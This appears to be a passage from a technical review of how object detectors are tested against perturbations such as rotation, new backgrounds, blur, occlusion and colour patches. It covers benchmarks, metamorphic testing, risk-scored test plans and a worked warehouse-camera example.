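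Testing an object at only a few positions may not reveal where a detector fails. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* used an image generator to paint objects at 2,000 random positions on the road in each of several street scenes. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain areas, even when every object was a robot, and these areas differed between scenes. ContextShift moves each object to only four positions, which could easily all fall outside such areas.

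Most tests also make one change at a time. Testing four angles, five sizes, four positions and 30 backgrounds separately takes 43 altered versions of each object, while testing every combination takes 2,400. Becker and colleagues apply one degradation at a time in their benchmark of blur, noise and camera faults. They warn that a detector that copes with artificial Gaussian blur may still fail when the camera moves or is out of focus, although the pictures look similar. Two widely used tools also apply different amounts of "Gaussian blur" at the same level, so the name of a change can mislead too.

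### Rendered scenes

Rendering avoids several of these limits. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2021) describes software that places 3D models of objects in a scene and lights them to match it. A tester can change the viewpoint, distance, background and surface of the object together, without leaving cutout edges. The software supports object detectors, but all the paper's experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier.

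In one experiment, a classifier was usually very accurate on an orange at twice the normal zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing zoom and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

In another experiment, Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. Accuracy was highest among skies, fields and mountains and lowest indoors and in cities, although mugs are far more common indoors. Accuracy also fell as the number of edges in the background rose, and they suggest that clutter matters more than a suitable setting. Clutter could also help explain why ContextShift's detectors lost accuracy on highly compatible backgrounds, since kitchens and libraries tend to be cluttered. Zlotnikov and colleagues removed backgrounds that contained detectable objects, which limits the clutter but leaves shelves, tiles and patterned walls.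 Comparing backgrounds with equal compatibility but different numbers of edges could test this explanation.

Rendering also lets testers follow up an unexpected result. Accuracy on the mug fell when its inside was visible, so Leclerc and colleagues varied its contents, which few testers would have thought to include in a list of perturbations. They filled it with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

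Rendered objects can also cause false alarms, because an object may be hard to recognise before anything in the scene is changed. The classifier recognised a rendered bowl in 17.5% of images that showed it in an easy pose on a white background, compared with 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls.

To check whether the failures also occur with real objects, Leclerc and colleagues chose five renderings of each object that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated them in a studio. The classifier's results on the photographs matched its results on the renderings 85% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, because the classifier got half of the chosen renderings right. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

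### Sorting errors on natural photographs

A tester can also start from a model's errors on ordinary photographs and look for their causes. For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same class. The annotators marked what was different, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, lighting, texture and occlusion. For each factor, the team then calculated

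error ratio = (error rate on photographs with that factor) / (error rate on all photographs).

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy was wrong on about a third of the photographs in which texture, occlusion or subcategory (an unusual breed or type) was a factor. This was 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall error rate of 16%. Across some 2,200 classifiers, the same three factors were most strongly associated with errors.

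ContextShift doesn't test texture, subcategory or occlusion, because its edits keep the object's surface and type and avoid covering it. Texture and occlusion could matter a great deal for a COCO detector. Subcategory probably matters less, because the detector has to recognise a dog but not name its breed.

Pose was among the factors that affected classifiers least in ImageNet-X, although rotation was the most damaging geometric change in ContextShift. These results are compatible because ImageNet-X reflects the poses that people actually photograph, which its annotators described with terms such as "side-view", "top-view" and "facing-left". Those are much milder changes than turning an object upside down. ContextShift measures the damage from a large rotation even if such rotations are rare in photographs.

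The annotations also show that training with random colour changes made classifiers more robust to differences in colour and brightness but less robust to differences in pose. A test that altered only colours would have shown only the improvement.

A factor associated with errors may not be their cause, because a photograph of a partly hidden object may also be dark or blurred. Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's own labels were less accurate for the factors that classifiers struggled with, so some apparent mistakes may be correct predictions on mislabelled photographs.

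### Do results on altered images predict natural failures?

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes often did not carry over to natural ones. Idrissi and colleagues later found that training methods designed to improve robustness brought no significant gain on the factors they studied, but larger training sets helped.

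For detectors, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* allows a direct comparison. It started with 179 photographs of real road obstacles and used an image generator to replace each obstacle with many different objects. The four detectors in the table search for whatever a written prompt describes. The table shows the percentage of objects they missed with each of two prompts, calculated from the published counts.

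| Detector | "object": real | "object": generated | "object on the street": real | "object on the street": generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14 | 16 | 9 | 26 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 15 | 25 | 30 | 26 |
| MDETR | 21 | 38 | 10 | 31 |
| YOLO-World | 88 | 89 | 26 | 49 |

With the prompt "object", the detectors ranked in the same order on generated images as on real ones. With "object on the street", OmDet-Turbo came last on real objects but tied for first on generated ones. The size of the losses was even harder to predict from the generated images. Faster R-CNN, which takes no prompt, missed 79% of the real objects but only 38% of the generated ones.

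The study also compared which scenes led to misses. The correlation between real and generated objects was 0.44 to 0.61, while different sets of generated objects correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.96. Part of this gap arises because each scene had only one real object but 20 generated ones in each set, so chance affected the real results much more.

Generated objects can also have unreliable labels. Grounding DINO's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was almost the same on real and generated objects (65 and 66), but its average over COCO's stricter thresholds was 55 on real objects and 20 on generated ones. The paper suggests that this is because the generated objects look unrealistic. A simpler explanation is that the generator did not always fill the area reserved for the object, so some labels were too large. In another set, where the objects often came out too small, the researchers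 lowered the required IoU to 0.1.

ContextShift's comparison with COCO-O is harder to interpret. All five detectors lost about half of their mAP on COCO-O, but in ContextShift's controlled test, their missed detections on new backgrounds rose by very different amounts. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that the controlled test reveals differences that COCO-O misses. Another possibility is that the two tests measure different things, since COCO-O changes the objects' appearance as well as their surroundings.

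Much of the contrast comes from comparing mAP with missed detections. The next table shows both kinds of measure for the same background test, with the other labelled objects still in the image.

| Detector | Rise in missed detections | Loss of AP |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 27.1% | 25% |
| D-FINE | 57.0% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.8% | 22% |
| RF-DETR | 51.4% | 25% |
| YOLO26M | 23.5% | 8% |

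Only YOLO26M stands out in AP, and it supports the second interpretation because its small loss on new backgrounds did not come with a smaller loss on COCO-O. But the five detectors' COCO-O losses are too similar to show whether one test predicts the other. A better comparison would include detectors whose COCO-O losses vary widely and report AP and missed detections on both tests.

Unedited COCO photographs are a closer match for the background test. AP was lower for objects in the least likely scenes than for those in the middle group, by 29.0% for YOLO26M, 27.7% for Faster R-CNN and 23.2% for RF-DETR. The order was reversed on pasted backgrounds, where YOLO26M lost the least and RF-DETR the most. This reversal is consistent with YOLO26M handling pasted objects better than unlikely scenes, but it is not conclusive, because the differences are small and the averages for pasted backgrounds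 give most weight to highly compatible scenes.

Natural test sets also have faults. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) drew bounding boxes on 5,875 photographs that people had taken of household objects in varied, sometimes odd, positions and places. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, EfficientDet's AP fell from 70.4 on COCO to 41.6 on these photographs, a relative loss of 41%, and DetectoRS's fell from 67.7 to 37.8, a loss of 44%. Both losses are close to the detectors' average loss under rotation in ContextShift.

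Some of that loss may come from the labels. Each photograph has one labelled object, and where several objects of the same class stood together, Borji tried to include them all in one box. A detector that correctly drew a separate box around each chair in a group could therefore fail. Viewpoint, rotation and background also vary together in these photographs, so the results show that detectors struggle with such scenes but not which change is responsible.

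### Could a person still find the object?

Most perturbation studies of detectors do not test people on the same images. ContextShift has no human results, so it cannot show how many of the objects the detectors missed were still recognisable to people.

Comparing models with people can help show whether a drop in accuracy comes from the model or from information missing from the image. In the occlusion tests by Kassaw and colleagues, people lost almost as much accuracy as the best classifier, so most of the drop reflects missing information. But with unusual poses, people who had enough time did clearly better than the networks.

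A few hundred images from each ContextShift test, rather than all 131,885, would be enough for a useful estimate of human performance, as long as no participant saw both the original and the altered version of a photograph. Participants would name the objects and draw boxes around them, and the tester would score their answers with the IoU threshold used for the detector. The most informative result would be the share of objects that most people found and the detector missed.

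## How are perturbation tests used to evaluate detectors in practice?

Engineers use perturbation tests mostly to check whether a detector suits a particular job, such as finding screws for a robot that refurbishes laptops. Papers on new DETR-style detectors concentrate instead on speed and accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### What papers on new detectors report

Peng and colleagues compare D-FINE with its rivals by AP on COCO's unaltered validation images, number of parameters, computation and latency (time per image). *RT-DETRv4* (2025) uses COCO AP and latency for all its evaluations. The headline results are of the same kind for two newer detectors, Le-DETR (Huang, Kane and colleagues, *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design*, 2026) and GTR (*GTR*, 2026). Robinson and colleagues also test RF-DETR on the 100 datasets of Roboflow100-VL, but they train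 it on each dataset first. Those scores show how well the detector adapts to new material when it has examples to learn from, not how well it copes with a change it was not trained for.

The gains in these papers can be very small. The medium-sized Le-DETR scores 0.2 mAP points higher than a comparable version of D-FINE. D-FINE lost 38% of its AP on ContextShift's rotated objects, and a buyer can't tell from a COCO score whether the newer Le-DETR would lose more or less.

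One obstacle may be the lack of an agreed test. Even speed is hard to compare between papers. Robinson and colleagues noticed that the D-FINE paper lists another detector, LW-DETR, as 25% faster than LW-DETR's developers had reported. They traced such differences to graphics processors slowing down when they overheat, and largely eliminated the differences by pausing for 200 milliseconds between images. Perturbation tests would need a similar convention for which changes to apply and how strong to make them.

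Outside benchmarks test detectors against some perturbations. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* plots detectors by year of publication and finds that accuracy on ordinary images has risen faster than robustness to image corruptions and deliberate attacks. Its software is public, so developers could run the same tests on a new detector before releasing it, but the tests do not cover rotated objects or new backgrounds.

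### Testing without labels

Metamorphic testing evaluates a detector without labels, so it works on datasets too large to label, like a million frames from a traffic camera. It counts how often the detector violates a metamorphic relation, such as "the boxes stay the same when the picture gets slightly darker".

Suppose a detector finds three people in a frame, but only two after the tester darkens it. If the change was too slight to hide anyone, at least one output must be wrong. Either the detector missed a real person in the darkened frame, or it mistook something else, such as a coat on a hook, for a person in the original. The test doesn't show which error occurred, so someone has to review the failures, but not the rest of a million-frame dataset.

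*TigAug* applies this method to traffic lights with 12 changes: rain, snow, fog, lens flare, three camera faults, and changes to the colour, position, number, orientation and size of the lights. Several rules keep the results plausible. A light moves sideways only by its own width, and rotation turns vertical lights into horizontal ones or the reverse. When the software turns a red light green, it also flips the light upside down, because otherwise the green lamp would be at the top, where the red one belongs.

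The changes lowered the mAP of four detectors by 39.8%. Retraining on altered images then raised mAP on the altered test images by 67.5%. If that gain is relative to the lowered score, the retrained detectors returned to about their original level (0.602 × 1.675 = 1.01). But the training images had been altered in the same ways as the test images.

Some violations are false reports, caused by the test rather than the detector. TigAug's developers judged 27.9% of their altered images unnatural. The rate of false reports could be much lower, because a detector should still find a plainly visible traffic light in an unnatural image, and these images had little effect on the scores. Wang and Su checked roughly 800 failures from their insertion test by hand, and all were real errors.

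*How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) proposes checking whether an altered image contains the intended change, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether the result is realistic. If the software was supposed to rotate a dog but left it upright, the detector can pass without being tested on rotation. The detector is also wrongly penalized for missing the cat next to the dog if the software erased it.

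Repeating a failed test cannot replace these checks. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), false failures were about as likely as real ones to recur in all ten runs (23% and 21%). A detector normally gives the same output every time for the same image, so repeating its tests would be even less informative.

Metamorphic tests can also reveal correct detections that do not depend on the object itself. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) used altered images to look for such cases and found that they made up more than 8.5% of the correct detections across ten detectors. These detections count as successes on COCO, but the detector may miss the same object in a different setting.

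### Searching for the smallest harmful change

TigAug and ContextShift apply a fixed list of changes. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues instead used an algorithm to search for small changes that make a detector fail. They worked with the Danish Technological Institute, whose robot removes screws to replace laptop screens. If its YOLO-based detector makes a mistake, the robot may leave the job unfinished or damage the laptop.

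Each change is a soft-edged patch of colour on or near a labelled object, a little like a reflection or a worn spot. Seven numbers describe it: two for its centre, one for its radius (8 to 80 pixels), one for the softness of its edge, and three for the shifts in red, green and blue (up to 48 steps out of 255). The search tries to lower three quantities at once: the detector's confidence in the correct class, the IoU of its boxes, and the size of the change. The last of these is

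(share of pixels affected) × (strength of the colour shift / 48).

A patch that covers 1% of the image at half the maximum strength scores 0.005. The algorithm, NSGA-II, keeps a varied set of patches and repeatedly recombines the best ones. The patches it keeps range from tiny ones that do little harm to larger ones that do more.

Between 10.4% and 26.3% of the generated patches made the three tested detectors fail, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% of random patches. In two of the detectors, the most common failure was a wrong class, at about 7.2 and 5.7 cases per image. In the third, it was a badly placed box, at about 2.7 per image. A developer could use this difference to choose a fix, because confusing a screw with an empty hole probably needs a different fix from a badly placed box.

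None of these percentages predicts how often the robot will fail in operation. The search is designed to find failures, so its failure rate partly measures how good the search is. The failure rate for random patches is closer to the risk in everyday use, although real reflections are not randomly placed either.

Isaku and colleagues also used metamorphic relations to check whether patches that caused no outright failure had still shifted the box or its confidence too far. The third detector was very stable by this measure, failing about 1% of the confidence checks and almost none of the position checks.

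### Standards and pass marks

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No detector could meet this definition if it were taken literally, since they all fail in enough fog or darkness. Wozniak, Segura and Mazo (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems*, note that the EU's AI Act treats robustness as a key requirement for high-risk systems, but find that existing standards and guidelines tend to be too general to help a tester choose a method.

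They developed a more concrete procedure on two systems: a road camera made by the company Lacroix, and a detector of lesions in CT scans that a testing company, Kereval, built as a demonstration. The tester lists the conditions the system might meet, with their expected frequencies, and gives each a risk score by multiplying three ratings from 1 to 5:

risk = exposure × likelihood × severity.

A shutter speed that is far too slow scored 1 × 2 × 5 = 10 for the road camera. Technicians test each camera before use, so the fault is unlikely, but it could contribute to accidents until someone corrects it.

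The tester then produces altered images in roughly the expected proportions, measures how much they differ from the originals, and compares the detector's performance on the two sets. For the CT scans, the changes included shifted lines of pixels, cut-off images, blur, and rotations of up to 20 degrees. AP fell from 0.340 to 0.246 and recall from 0.510 to 0.384.

Wozniak and colleagues judge whether such a drop is acceptable by setting a limit that depends on d, the measured difference between the images. An expert estimated that people find the scans much harder to read once d exceeds 0.25. Up to that point, performance may fall by at most 0.01. The altered scans had an average d of 0.154, so the 0.01 limit applied and the detector clearly failed.

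The rule is oddly lenient above 0.25, where the permitted drop is d itself. The permitted loss jumps from 0.01 at d = 0.24 to 0.26 at d = 0.26, so a detector with a starting AP of 0.34 could lose three quarters of its accuracy and still pass. A limit that rises gradually from 0.01 would avoid this jump.

Testers often have difficulty setting the performance threshold a detector must meet to pass. Wozniak and colleagues interviewed five experienced engineers and testers at Kereval, and three named this threshold as a problem in their current work. Some had avoided setting one by making the perturbations steadily more severe and watching how performance declined. This helps compare two detectors but does not show whether either is good enough.

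### Monitoring a detector in use

Tests before installation cannot cover everything that will happen to a camera. A detector's confidence scores also don't reliably reveal a bad image, because a badly degraded frame may produce no boxes, just as an empty room may. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker and colleagues therefore add a monitor that assesses the image separately from the detections.

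The monitor is a small network that takes features from the detector's backbone and turns each image into a vector z of length 1. In training, it sees pairs of different photographs with the same damage, such as blur followed by compression, and learns to give them similar vectors. It also learns to give different vectors to photographs with different damage. The vectors therefore come to describe the damage and not the scene. Becker and colleagues then compute a reference vector μ from undamaged images and score each new image by

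S = 1 − z · μ.

An image scores 0 if its vector points in the same direction as the reference vector, and the score rises as the two directions diverge. The user sets the alarm threshold by deciding what share of undamaged images may trigger it, and may have to set it again after changing the camera.

That share needs to be very small. At one frame per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 864 false alarms a day. Requiring the score to stay high for a minute would remove many of them, but a dirty lens would still trigger the alarm.

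Becker and colleagues built versions of the monitor for RT-DETR and three YOLO detectors. They report that it separates clean from degraded images well, including in natural bad weather and under kinds of damage that differed from those in training. In its main version, the monitor runs alongside the detector and leaves the detections unchanged. It does not predict which boxes are wrong. Because it responds little to scene content, it will probably not flag a sharp, well-lit picture of an overturned car, so the user still has to test for such cases in advance.

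### A test plan for a warehouse camera

Suppose a company mounts a camera above a warehouse aisle, and a detector uses it to warn forklift drivers about people in the way. The figures for this company are invented. The testing team first uses recorded video and staff interviews to identify conditions that could occur in the aisle, then gives each one a risk score, as Wozniak and colleagues do.

| Condition | Change to the test images | Strengths | Exposure × likelihood × severity |
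|---|---|---|---|
| Person partly behind a pallet | paste in pallets photographed on site | 20%, 40% and 60% of the person hidden | 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 |
| Dirty lens | blur, lower contrast | matched to photographs through a dusty cover | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 |
| Half the lamps off | darken the image | 70%, 50% and 30% of normal brightness | 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 |
| Camera knocked out of line | rotate the whole image | 3, 6 and 12 degrees | 1 × 3 × 5 = 15 |
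| New racks or floor markings | replace the background | photographs of other aisles | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

The team leaves snow and upside-down people off the list because they will not appear in the camera's view. A knocked camera gets a low total score because it is rare, but it would affect every frame until someone noticed. The team therefore tests every condition rated 5 for severity, whatever its total score.

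Some conditions are easier to photograph than to imitate. A tester at Kereval said that turning a daytime image into a night-time one, for example, is complex and very costly to automate. In a warehouse, the team can switch off half the lamps and take pictures, then use artificially darkened images only to cover more people and positions. The team also needs real photographs of people kneeling to pick something up.

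Equal steps in a software setting can change the image by very unequal amounts. In the road-camera study, Wozniak and colleagues simulated a poor lens with a setting from 0 to 1. The measured difference from the original image was already 0.223 at a setting of 0.25, and only 0.303 at 1. The team would learn little from testing 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so it chooses settings evenly spaced by measured difference. It also asks colleagues whether they can still see the person at the strongest level.

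Every test frame with a pasted pallet has two other versions, the untouched original and a control in which the person is cut out and pasted back in place. The frames come from many days because a hundred consecutive frames of one worker contain little more information than a single frame.

The team tests the exact file that will be installed with the camera. Developers often convert a detector to 16-bit numbers to make it faster, but Robinson and colleagues found that a simple conversion cut the AP of the medium-sized D-FINE from 55.1 to 0.5. A team that tested only the original file would have missed this drop, which is far larger than any in its table. Changing the export settings brought the AP back to 55.0.

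Next, the team uses a separate set of ordinary frames to choose the confidence threshold. It picks the lowest threshold that gives at most one false warning per 1,000 frames, and keeps it for all the tests. Drivers might begin to ignore the warnings if there were more false ones.

The pass mark also comes before the results. With the site's safety engineer, the team decides that a 40% occlusion may cause at most 5 additional misses per 100 people, compared with the control. The test gives these counts:

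| Height of the person in the image | People | Missed, original | Missed, control | Missed, 40% hidden | Additional misses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 pixels | 100 | 15 | 18 | 48 | 30.0 |
| 60 to 150 pixels | 400 | 18 | 20 | 32 | 3.0 |
| Over 150 pixels | 500 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 38 | 43 | 90 | 4.7 |

The detector passes overall but fails badly on people who appear small in the image. They are the furthest from the camera, but a forklift driver at that end of the aisle may be right next to them. Although the sample is only 100 people, chance is very unlikely to explain the result. If the detector missed 33 people it had found in the control and found 3 it had missed, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in misses runs from about 20 to 40 per 100.

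Before asking for changes, the team checks whether the failures are real. It picks 20 of the new misses and 20 of the people the detector still found behind a pasted pallet. For each one, a colleague stands in the same spot behind a real pallet, with about the same part of the body hidden. The detector misses 15 of the first 20 and 2 of the other 20. So 5 of the 20 suspected failures did not recur, a false-report rate of 25%, although with so few cases the true rate could be between about 11% and 47%. The 2 unexpected misses are just as useful, because the detector had found those people in the edited images.

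The weakness at the far end of the aisle is real, and the company could respond by adding a second camera, raising the input resolution or training on more images of distant, partly hidden people. If the company retrains the detector, the team repeats the test with pallets, people and staged photographs that were not used in training.
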